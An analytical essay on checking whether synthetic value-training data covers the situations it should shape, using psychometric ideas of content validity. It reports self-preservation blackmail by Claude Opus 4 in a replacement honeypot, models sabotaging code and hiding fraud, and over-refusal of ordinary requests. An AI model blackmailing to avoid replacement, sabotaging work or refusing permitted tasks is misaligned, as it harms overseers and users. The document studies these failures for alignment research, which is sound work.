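# Ensuring That Synthetic Value Training Data Covers the Situations It Is Meant to Shape

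## How synthetic value training data is made, and how it can miss what matters

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two main stages of building one. In pretraining, the model learns to continue books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and in the process acquires facts, habits of reasoning and a large repertoire of characters whose speech and behavior it can imitate. The result is a base model, which will continue any text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant's replies look the way the developer wants.

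Some of this later training teaches skills, such as mathematics or programming. The rest concerns conduct, such as what the model refuses to do, what it discloses, and how it acts when its instructions conflict with somebody's interests. Value training data is the text that developers use to shape conduct, and models now write much of it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a constitution, a long statement of how Claude should behave and why. OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. When Anthropic announced a new constitution, it said that Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution might matter and rankings of possible responses.

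The values should hold wherever people use the model, and no dataset can contain all of those situations. A situation is all the circumstances in which a model must act: who asks, for what, with which tools, under what pressure and with how much oversight. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's own safety training, concede that they cannot list and train on every scenario in which Claude might misbehave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, name "insufficient coverage" of training contexts as one of two reasons why post-training may fail to align a model; the other is data that fits several motives equally well. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations in which the values should hold. It is hard to check from the dataset alone, because a developer can count, sort and search the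 examples that were generated but not the ones that are missing.

### Documents, conversations and environments

Value training data comes in three forms. One is synthetic documents, which imitate pretraining material such as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and short stories. Baines and colleagues define alignment midtraining as training a pretrained base model on documents of this kind with alignment-relevant content, generally before any fine-tuning on dialogues. Anthropic calls the method synthetic document fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reprints part of one such document, which outlines a story called "The Watcher Within", about an AI monitor in a data centre that has to choose between deception and openness. The document comes from a dataset that Tice and colleagues (2026) built for *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether writing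 about AI in the training text changes how a model behaves.

Documents can explain reasons at length, while example answers often leave the reason unclear. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prefers cream cheese to cheeses such as Brie in every training conversation. Those answers could reflect a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or just a set of opinions about cheese. Li and colleagues therefore train the model on documents about the model spec between pretraining and fine-tuning, so that it learns the intended reason before it learns the answers.

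Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations. Each pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants, and training makes the model more likely to respond that way. The prompt often combines a system prompt, in which whoever deploys the model sets its role and rules, with the user's message. Some examples also show the model calling tools, which means operating software such as an email client.

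A reinforcement learning environment supplies a prompt, sometimes tools, and a rule for scoring the model's behaviour, but no ready-made answer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In Anthropic's harmlessness environments, most user messages contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, which is a prompt designed to get past the model's training. Kutasov and colleagues have used the same sets of prompts for both conversations and environments. A situation missing from the prompts will be missing from training with either method.

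### How Anthropic generates the data

Generating text in bulk creates a tradeoff between quality and diversity, which Kutasov and colleagues handle by branching. Their worked example is a collection of documents that imitates what a well-aligned model might have found about itself on the internet. The prompt at every layer includes a preamble that states the purpose of the collection. The preamble also specifies a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and encourages material that looks off topic, such as fiction about AIs that behave well.

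Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits these into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Given the full constitution, it drafts several documents at a time for each subtype, because documents written together are more likely to differ. A fresh instance of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it. The developers then score every document for consistency with the constitution and keep those that score well. Anthropic's document collections, which include some fiction, grew to more than 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than any team will read.

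The conversations in what Anthropic calls the "difficult advice" dataset come from a similar process. In each one, a user asks for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

1. Claude receives the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, here a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. It lists principles from the constitution that bear on the problem.
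2. For each principle it proposes types of prompt. Kutasov and colleagues keep this instruction very open so that the model can range widely.
3. For each combination of principle and prompt type it invents a scenario that should test a model's commitment to the principle.
4. It turns the scenario into a system prompt and a user message.
5. A model gives a first response. Claude then reviews the scenario, prompt and response together and rewrites the prompt, partly to remove patterns that keep recurring.
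6. A model answers the new prompt with a relevant part of the constitution added to its instructions.
7. A fresh instance of Claude compares the answer with the constitution and rewrites it to fit more closely.

In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the user is a cybersecurity architect for a regional power grid. A rule requires human sign-off before any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay it causes. The user asks how high to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number, suggests automating only low-impact measures that are easy to reverse, and says the sign-off procedure itself may be the bottleneck. The dilemma is the user's throughout, and Claude has no tools to act on the grid.

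In both processes, a language model chooses the branches at each branching point. The prompts encourage breadth, and the results may well be broad, but nothing guarantees it. Omissions near the top also exclude more documents. With a hundred types and several thousand subtypes, each type has a few dozen subtypes on average, so if Claude never lists a type, the collection lacks those subtypes and all their documents, and nobody could detect the loss from the size of the finished collection.

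The quality checks don't detect such gaps, because every document could pass even if all of them omitted the same circumstances. Kutasov and colleagues tell the reviewing instance not to mark a document down for treating only a small part of the constitution. That is sensible for a single document, but it means breadth has to be checked later across the whole collection, and the published process ends with scoring each document for consistency.

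Kutasov and colleagues give two descriptions of the advice process, and these imply different coverage. In the main text, the process begins by dividing the constitution into sections, which would at least give every section some prompts. In the appendix, which the list above follows, Claude begins by picking out the principles relevant to one known problem, so the range of the data depends on what the developers already worry about and which principles Claude judges relevant. Even covering every section would not ensure that the data covers the situations where each section applies. A passage on respecting oversight can apply to a chat about homework or to an agent with access to a company's servers, and the passage alone does not determine which the model will write about.

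The experiments on the process also don't settle how much breadth matters. Kutasov and colleagues removed prompt rewriting and response rewriting in turn and found response rewriting far more important, but that result concerns the quality of the text for a given spread of scenarios. Meanwhile, developers are delegating more of the choice of data to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose both the training method and the data.

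### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

A test revealed the clearest known case of a coverage gap. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card, a report on the models' testing, which was the first to include a detailed alignment assessment. One simulated scenario drew wide attention, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* later described it in full. The model plays Alex, an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. Its system prompt gives it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails show that an executive named Kyle plans to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair.

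The experimenters wrote the emails to rule out honest options. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and most of the 16 models compared, which came from several developers, did so at least sometimes. This kind of test is called a honeypot evaluation, a simulated scenario that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave.

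Kutasov and colleagues first considered three explanations for the bad behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for capabilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude never properly learned how to act in such a scenario and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version of the same work, gives only two explanations, that post-training encouraged the behaviour or that it failed to discourage something already present in the pretrained model. Both versions largely attribute the behaviour to the failure to discourage it.

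When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use, in which a model operates software itself to carry out a task. That had been enough while people mostly talked to the models, but the blackmail test had the model use tools to manage an inbox.

A mismatch like this makes the explanation plausible, and the experiments support it to varying degrees. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, concentrated on alignment data, on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and levelled off early. If the training had been rewarding this misbehaviour, the rate should have risen. A small drop followed by a plateau is roughly what we would expect if the training never covered the situation. Kutasov and colleagues also saw alignment improve during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model with no special preparation.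 They count this against both rival explanations, accidental rewards and spillover from capabilities training. It seems to be stronger evidence against accidental rewards, because the environments in that run targeted harmlessness.

They also reduced misalignment by changing only the data, using better example responses and adding documents before fine-tuning. These improvements are weaker evidence about the cause than they seem, since good data might also fix a fault that bad rewards had produced. They came closer to a direct test when they added tool definitions to chat environments where the tools had no use. This supplied something the training had lacked without changing the user's request, and it produced a small but significant improvement, although the system prompts changed at the same time.

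A more speculative idea is that, in situations its value training data doesn't cover, a model reverts to its "pretraining prior", the behaviour that pretraining alone would produce. On this account, Claude treats the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories tend to go, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly. The background theory comes from Marks and colleagues, who describe the assistant as one of many characters a model can produce, and post-training as refining that character. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the dangerous AI in discussions of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

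Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good conduct to a single character. But the rate of misbehavior under the name Claude was still quite high, so departing from that character can explain only part of it.

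OpenAI's experiment is evidence against a strong version of the idea. Its researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two copies scored about the same on most tests that were very unlike the documents. One exception was a blackmail scenario, where the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better. Neither copy had safety training, so they are only loosely comparable to Claude. In any case, the evidence for a gap in Claude 4's training does not depend on what filled it.

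Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found frontier models sabotaging code and helping to conceal fraud in other simulated jobs.

### Missing situations, surface patterns and the wrong variety

Claude 4's alignment data was missing situations that involve tool use. Studying the existing examples more closely would not have revealed this gap to anyone who wasn't already thinking about tool use. To find such gaps, a developer needs an independent account of what the data should contain.

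Data can also cover the right situations and still teach the wrong thing, because a surface pattern appears too often. Many of the system prompts that Claude generated for Anthropic began with "You are", and the instructions for writing documents ban common names such as Chen and Johnson to avoid repetition. If good behaviour always appears alongside a stock phrase, a model can learn to produce the behaviour when it sees the phrase. A checklist of situations would not reveal this problem, so finding it requires comparing the wording of many examples.

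Another mistake is to trust a score that measures the wrong kind of variety. Kutasov and colleagues describe their original harmlessness environments as "diverse in topic", yet most had the same form, with a harmful request in the user's message and a short system prompt or none. These environments would have scored high on a measure based on subject matter. The blackmail test differed from them in ways other than topic. The model had a goal of its own, discovered the threat while reading email, and was not talking to a human.

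Fixing one of these faults can cause another. Suppose a developer notices that tool use is missing and generates five thousand tool-use scenarios from one template, each set in a different industry. This narrows the gap and raises the dataset's topic score, but it also adds five thousand copies of the template's phrasing.

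## Which situations the data is meant to shape

The target domain of a value training dataset is the set of situations in which the intended values should hold, with a weight for each kind of situation. The weights add up to 100% and show how much each kind matters to the developer. It makes no sense to ask whether the data has good coverage until someone has stated both the situations and the weights.

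Suppose a dataset has 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them the model only talks, and in 100 it also operates software. One developer weights situations by how often they occur, which puts 90% of the weight on talk and 10% on tool use. Another weights them by how much damage a misbehaving model could do, and puts half the weight on tool use. To measure how well the data fits, for each kind of situation we can take the smaller of its share of the data and its weight, then add these up. The first developer gets 90% + 10% = 100%, and the second gets 50% + 10% = 60%. A third developer, who doesn't separate talk from tool use, has only one kind of situation and gets 100% whatever the data contains. Claude 4's alignment data, which was mostly chat, would have scored 100% under this third approach.

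A developer can decide which situations to cover, and how much weight to give each, using records of real use, the clauses of a constitution or model spec, known failures, or estimates of harm. The choice of source greatly affects what the data contains.

### Records of real use

Data designers can use usage records to find situations instead of imagining them. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to discard those with mainly factual answers, which left 308,210. Claude then labelled the values in its own responses, counting any normative consideration that seemed to have shaped the answer, and this produced 3,307 distinct values. Some, such as helpfulness and transparency, appeared in all sorts of tasks. Others appeared in particular circumstances, such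 as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. The second group is more useful to a data designer because it links values to the situations that call for them. However, the labels cover only the values Claude expressed, so they don't show where it neglected a value that mattered.

Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations. A situation that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 7% chance of appearing in a sample of 700,000, and if it did appear, this rule would probably remove it.

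Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, measured stakes instead. A model rated 249,834 Claude.ai conversations on whether the user could undo the task, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. Of the conversations that contained a task, 20% were ephemeral, meaning private and fully reversible, 24% were operational, 44% were consequential and 12% were high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes. So even a developer who weights situations purely by frequency should include many serious ones.

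The sample left out Anthropic's agentic products, where the model does the most on its own. It also left out some misuse. Anthropic (2026) says that when it shared the data with outside researchers, it altered or removed categories describing how users got around its safeguards. That is a sensible precaution with published data, but those are among the situations where the values most need to hold.

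Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rated nearly a million agent tool calls, each a single action, on scales of risk and autonomy. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Counting by action gives a coding agent that edits a file fifty times fifty times the weight of an agent that sends one disastrous email. Weighting by frequency therefore depends on whether the developer counts actions, conversations, users or deployments. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* sampled 20 languages equally, which suits a comparison between languages but gives each one 5% of the weight regardless of how many people use it.

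Developers without their own traffic can use public datasets. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) starts from two of them, PRISM and WildChat, to build a list of value-laden tasks, which it crosses with a list of topics so that the same topic can appear as a request for an opinion or as a practical question about what to do. However, WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and Anthropic found that some questions that sorted WildChat conversations well produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

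### Clauses, and the places where they conflict

A constitution or model spec records what the developer intends, including for rare situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the spec is meant to be a complete list of the high-level policies relevant to evaluation. OpenAI released test scenarios alongside it that are meant to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples each. A developer could build training data the same way.

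Clauses don't come with weights that set how many examples each should get. If every clause gets the same number, a subject that the drafters happened to split into ten clauses gets ten times as much data as a subject they covered in one. Clauses also leave most of the circumstances unspecified, as do the sections of Anthropic's constitution.

Situations where two clauses conflict are easy to miss because they don't belong to either clause. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from Huang and colleagues' list of values and had three models write user requests that set the two values against each other. They also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values, which makes a neutral answer harder. In one, a user wants a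 paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. After discarding refusals and failed attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios, from which they identified a varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the twelve answers were matched to the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more means that two models were at least three points apart, for instance one neutral and one extreme. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the disagreement involved most of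 the models in more than 70,000.

Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, so disagreement among models trained on the same spec is more informative. They should converge where the spec is clear. Where it contradicts itself or doesn't cover a case, training gives inconsistent signals and each model can settle on a different answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five, judged the answers by majority vote.

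The judges found all five answers doubtful or in breach of the spec in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by the amount of disagreement, this rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

Some of the flagged scenarios exposed a contradiction in the spec. When a request carries some risk but might be legitimate research, a helpful answer breaks the safety rules and a refusal breaks the instruction to assume best intentions. Others exposed an important omission. In one, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, and every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways of staying safe, while others just refused. The judges passed all of these answers, so the spec offered no basis for preferring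 the more helpful ones.

Disagreement between models helps locate such places, but it is a noisy signal. Even where disagreement was high, at least one OpenAI model gave an acceptable answer in about 90% of scenarios. The judges agreed only moderately, mostly because they read the spec's wording differently. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that pretraining and other parts of training make models differ, so disagreement does not prove that a problem in the spec caused it. Models can also agree and all be wrong. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues count as a breach of the spec's rule about presenting any point of view.

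The mix of scenarios differs from the mix of situations the data is meant to shape. Random pairing gives every pair of values the same chance of being used, regardless of how often the two conflict in practice or how much is at stake. The generating models also refused many requests to write scenarios about biological and chemical risks, so these are under-represented. A developer who trained on the collection as it stands would have the least data on some of the most serious situations.

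The situation also includes whether the model has to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on value comparisons and moral dilemmas. When both kinds of question allowed the answers "Depends" and "Equal Preference", many models chose these answers so often that the values they endorsed in the abstract no longer predicted which values they favoured in the dilemmas. A model trained only on forced choices would get no practice in recognising when to ask for more information or decline to choose.

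### Known failures and expected harm

Known failures have the advantage of being real. A developer who has watched a model blackmail an executive knows that something needs fixing and has a detailed example to work from. Anthropic's "difficult advice" data started from a known problem of this sort. But a list of known failures contains only what somebody noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that were not really their own. These conversations received more approval than average in user-submitted feedback, so a developer who collected failures from complaints would have missed them.

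The same study shows that frequency can be a poor guide to potential harm. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, software development made up about 40% of use, but fewer than 1% of the software conversations had moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality, as when the model confirms a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of all conversations. A dataset of 100,000 examples weighted by frequency would therefore include only 76 examples of this, and about 40,000 about software. Yet Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for this distortion.

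Weighting by expected harm corrects for this. The weight of a situation becomes proportional to its frequency multiplied by the harm that results if the model behaves badly there. (A fuller version would also multiply by the chance that the model does behave badly without the training.)

Some situations are much rarer. Suppose that in one of every ten million conversations, a person with the skills and materials to make a biological weapon asks for the one step they are missing. At 100 million conversations a day, this happens ten times a day. But if a dataset of 100,000 examples covered situations in proportion to how often they occur, it would contain a hundredth of an example of this one, which in practice means none.

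For harm weights, let *f* be the frequency, one in ten million, and let *H* be the harm from a bad answer here, measured in multiples of the average harm from a bad answer elsewhere. The situation's share of the data is then *fH* / (*fH* + 1 − *f*), which gives these results:

| Harm relative to an average conversation (*H*) | Share of the data | Examples in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as frequency weights) | 0.00001% | 0.01 |
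| 10 thousand | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 million | 9.1% | 9,091 |
| 10 million | 50% | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 99% | 99,010 |

Harm weights rightly put the situation into the data, but the amount then depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. A developer who followed the bottom rows literally would train the model on almost nothing else. The formula also gives the nine-thousandth example of a situation the same value as the first, which seems very unlikely to be right. A more workable rule would guarantee every serious situation, however rare, enough examples to shape behaviour, and allocate the rest of the data by some mixture of frequency and harm. The right minimum depends on how models learn, so no choice of weights can determine it.

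Weighting situations heavily by harm can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble a dangerous one, and these harmless requests are far more common. Zhang and colleagues found models refusing to write ordinary code that uses Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of the language, and they suggest that safety training may have made larger models too quick to refuse. A developer who adds a hundred examples of a would-be weapon maker should therefore also add biology students with innocent questions, even though these add almost nothing to the estimate of harm. Unnecessary refusals should count as harm too, though few people remember to include them when listing dangers.

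### What psychologists know about sampling situations

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Egon Brunswik, who studied perception from the 1930s to the 1950s, pointed out that experimenters sampled people carefully but made up the situations in which they tested them. Their results might therefore hold for people in general but only in laboratories. His remedy, representative design, was to sample situations as well. In one study, an experimenter interrupted a student at intervals during her ordinary life and asked her to estimate the sizes of whatever she was looking at.

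This method preserves how features of situations occur together. For example, AI agents that have access to tools are often doing programming work. A designer who invents scenarios can easily get such combinations wrong, and a sample of real use would show which ones are typical. But a faithful copy may be the wrong goal for training, because if tool use nearly always appears alongside programming, a model might learn to be careful with tools only when it is writing code. The designer would then want to break the pattern deliberately by including agents that use tools for other work, such as handling payroll or booking hospital appointments. Representative sampling also doesn't help with very rare situations, for the same reason that usage records don't.

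Later psychologists looked for a standard set of terms for describing any situation. In 2014, John Rauthmann and colleagues published a taxonomy called DIAMONDS, which has eight dimensions: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. Each describes how a situation seems to the people in it. A job interview might be high on duty and intellect, and a quarrel with a landlord high on adversity and negativity. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) adopts the taxonomy for software assistants because it is designed to cover daily situations and has a validated scale for measuring them. It also notes that the ratings correlate with how people behave.

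The taxonomy has two uses in data design. *HumanLLM* (2026) uses the eight dimensions to make generated scenarios more varied. The dimensions can also describe existing text. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) prompted DeepSeek-R1 to rate texts from 1 to 9 on each dimension, explain each rating and pick out the phrases that supported it. A developer could use similar prompts to discover, for example, that hardly any training conversations involve deception.

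But Rauthmann and colleagues devised DIAMONDS for people, whose ability to send email, for example, does not change from one moment to the next. None of the eight dimensions covers what tools the model has, who oversees it or whether its actions can be undone. The power-grid architect, for example, asks Claude how high to set the threshold for human sign-off. The ratings might hardly change if Claude instead controlled the grid and had to decide whether to wait for sign-off, yet Claude 4's training missed a similar difference. A designer could keep the eight dimensions for the human side of a situation but would have to add others for the model's side.

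### A deployment that does not exist yet

A model might run a town's water supply for months at a time, taking most of its instructions from other companies' models, while a human engineer reviews its decisions once a quarter. No records of such a deployment exist, so its frequency weight is zero, and it has no known failures. OpenAI usually writes its spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead and adds rules as new products appear. General clauses about honesty or side effects would apply to the water supply from the first day, but OpenAI would add specific ones at about the same time as the product appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) expresses the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and mentions small beta tests as another source. A beta test would help here, but only after somebody had built the system.

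Only weighting by expected harm can give the water supply any weight before such a deployment exists. This requires guessing how likely the deployment is to appear while the model is in service. The guess may be poor, but it is better than the zero that usage records imply. Anthropic expects riskier and more autonomous uses of agents to become more common, so a developer who relies on last year's traffic will probably give those uses too little weight.

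One could object that talk of covering the target domain is empty because nobody can list the situations in it. The developers more or less agree that such a list is impossible. OpenAI says that training can never fully cover the space of possible behaviours, and compares its spec to a written constitution, which needs case law because its drafters cannot foresee every case.

The best reply is that a developer can describe a domain without listing every situation in it. Eight dimensions with five possible values each require only forty entries but define 390,625 combinations. Facet design, a method from psychological testing, does this systematically. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they paired 3,307 values, which gave them nearly 5.5 million pairs they could sample from without writing them all out. The water supply example is a new combination of familiar features: instructions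 from another model, control over physical equipment, a long task, infrequent review and effects that are hard to undo. A developer with those dimensions could have generated training scenarios for it before anyone proposed building it.

I think this reply refutes the claim that coverage is meaningless, but two difficulties remain. Someone still has to weight the combinations, because many will be absurd or trivial and equal weights would waste data on them. A short list of dimensions can also leave out much of how situations differ. When Anthropic compressed 339 groups of values into four axes, those axes captured only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Situations may compress better than values, but there is no reason to assume they do.

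A missing dimension is the more dangerous problem, because the data can cover every combination of the other dimensions without revealing the gap. Developers can use new failures to check for a missing dimension. If the existing dimensions can describe the failure, the domain included it, but the developer gave it too little weight or too few examples. If they cannot, the list needs another dimension. For example, a developer who had described situations only by topic and harmfulness could not have told the blackmail test apart from a chat about blackmail.

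## Content validity: relevance and representativeness

Once a developer has described the target domain and weighted its parts, someone has to check the data against that description. Designers of psychological and educational tests have faced a similar task for decades. An examiner can't ask a pupil every possible algebra question, so an exam might contain forty, and the score serves as evidence of how the pupil would do on the rest. The quality of that evidence depends partly on which forty questions the examiner picked. Psychologists discuss this as content validity.

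*Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes, Richard and Kubany, 1995) defines content validity as how far the parts of a test are "relevant to and representative of the targeted construct for a particular assessment purpose". A construct is whatever the test is supposed to measure, such as depression or skill at algebra.

An item is relevant if it belongs to the construct. A questionnaire about post-traumatic stress should ask about insomnia and distressing memories, and every question about alcohol dependence makes it less relevant. Items are representative if the number covering each part of the construct matches that part's importance. Haynes and colleagues imagine a questionnaire on panic attacks with three questions about fear of dying and only one about heart symptoms. A treatment that reduced patients' heart symptoms but not their fear of dying would barely change the total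 score.

The words "for a particular purpose" mean that no test has content validity in general. A set of questions about depression may be good enough for brief screening but not detailed enough for planning treatment. Content validity also tends to decline as ideas about the construct change. Schemes from the 1960s for observing how couples talk became less valid when later research showed that tone of voice and gesture mattered. Similarly, Claude 4's alignment data became inadequate once people gave the models tools.

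Haynes and colleagues apply the definition to everything that can affect the result, including the instructions and the situations that a test depicts. Their checklist marks the steps that test developers most often overlook, including choosing the situations and stating what the domain excludes. They describe how Fagot (1992) chose situations for a video test of parental discipline. Twenty parents of toddlers supplied examples of risky behaviour, thirty other parents rated these for risk and annoyance, and Fagot filmed fourteen of the highest-rated, such as a child riding a tricycle into the street. An AI developer could do the same with nurses or grid engineers, who would probably suggest situations that a language model would not generate.

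### Narrow tests and stray clues

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two threats to any test. "Construct underrepresentation" means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means scores also depend on something other than the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose is unfairly hard for poor readers. Irrelevant factors can also make an exam too easy, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer or a pupil has already read the passage in a comprehension test.

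Both threats have counterparts in value training data. A coverage gap is a form of underrepresentation. A template artifact, such as a stock phrase that accompanies every example of good behaviour, works like wording in an exam question that gives away the answer. The artifact does more lasting damage, because an examiner can drop a bad question and recalculate the marks, while a trained model carries what it learned from the phrase into every later conversation.

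Irrelevant difficulty could also cause problems, mainly in reinforcement learning. Suppose a scenario about reporting fraud depends on an obscure point of tax law. A model that misreads the law may get a low score even though it handled the ethical question well, and training would then discourage conduct the developer wants.

People often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick gives the example of skill at explaining mathematics, which distorts scores on a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", as American mathematics teachers have defined it. Similarly, if all the honest answers in a dataset are also gentle, the developer has to consult the constitution to decide whether the data is meant to teach gentleness too.

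Messick also gives representativeness two meanings. A test can sample what people do in a domain, or it can focus on what distinguishes experts from everyone else, and these usually require different tasks. For a language model, the first approach would produce mostly everyday requests. The second would favour situations like the blackmail test, where models with good values act differently from models with bad ones.

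### Whether content validity is a kind of validity

Some specialists wanted to abandon the term. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, found that test experts used it for six different things:

- how well the questions sample the content
- how well the answers sample the behaviour of interest
- whether the content is relevant to what the user wants to assess
- whether the answers are relevant to it
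- how clearly the test developer has defined the domain
- whether the questions are technically sound

Fitzpatrick argues that a test is valid to the extent that people can soundly interpret its scores, which only studies of those scores can establish. Even if experts agree that a set of mathematics problems perfectly represents the syllabus, the scores could mostly reflect how fast pupils read. She therefore doesn't count judgements about the questions as a form of validity, and renames them "content representativeness", "content relevance" and "domain clarity". The two meanings of "content validity" that concern answers already fall under construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it should. Technically sound questions are important, but they don't show what the test measures either. Since this leaves nothing for "content validity" to refer to, she recommends dropping the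 term.

Later theorists still used content evidence but stopped treating content validity as a separate kind of validity. Messick treats validity as a single overall judgement about what scores mean and how people may use them. Content is one of its six aspects, and others include whether people answer by the intended mental process and whether results hold in other settings. Haynes and colleagues likewise treat content validity as one component of construct validity.

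This answer accepts Fitzpatrick's premise that nobody can learn what scores mean just by inspecting the questions, but rejects her conclusion because inspection can still supply part of the evidence. The answer seems right, and her premise applies equally to training data. A developer who has shown that a dataset covers the target domain still has to test the model, because coverage is a property of the dataset.

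Good test results don't prove good coverage. As Haynes and colleagues point out, a scheme for observing couples that omits tone of voice might still predict which couples will separate. A model trained on data with serious gaps could similarly pass every available evaluation if the evaluations missed the same situations.

Theorists still disagree about what validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On the causal account, the construct must exist and must cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, which comes from Messick, validity depends on whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from scores. On the nomological account, a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable tasks. Freiesleben prefers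 the nomological account for language models because it doesn't require showing that a model has reasoning inside it.

He also recommends working out the network before writing any test items, because people who start with the items tend to leave out parts of the construct. This is good advice for value training data too. A developer who first asks how honesty relates to tact, confidentiality and persuasion will have a list of borderline cases to write scenarios about.

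### Rating items and comparing proportions

In 1975 C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to turn expert opinion into a number. Each member of a panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio is then

CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *n*ₑ is the number of experts who chose "essential" and *N* is the number who rated the item. If 9 out of 10 choose it, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. An even split gives 0, and the range runs from −1 to 1. Lawshe's table of minimum values requires 0.62 from a panel of ten, so an item with eight votes, which scores 0.6, just misses.

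The ratio measures only the items already in a dataset, so it can't detect missing topics. If a dataset contained only a thousand scenarios about dangerous chemistry, and every panelist rated each one "essential", the average would be 1, the highest possible score. The "essential" rating also suits training data poorly, because removing any one conversation from a dataset of 100,000 would make little difference.

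Time is another obstacle. Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* describes the arithmetic as slow and prone to error for tests with hundreds of items. If ten experts each spent two minutes on each of 100,000 conversations, the ratings would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person. A panel could instead rate a few hundred kinds of situation and then check a random sample of conversations from each.

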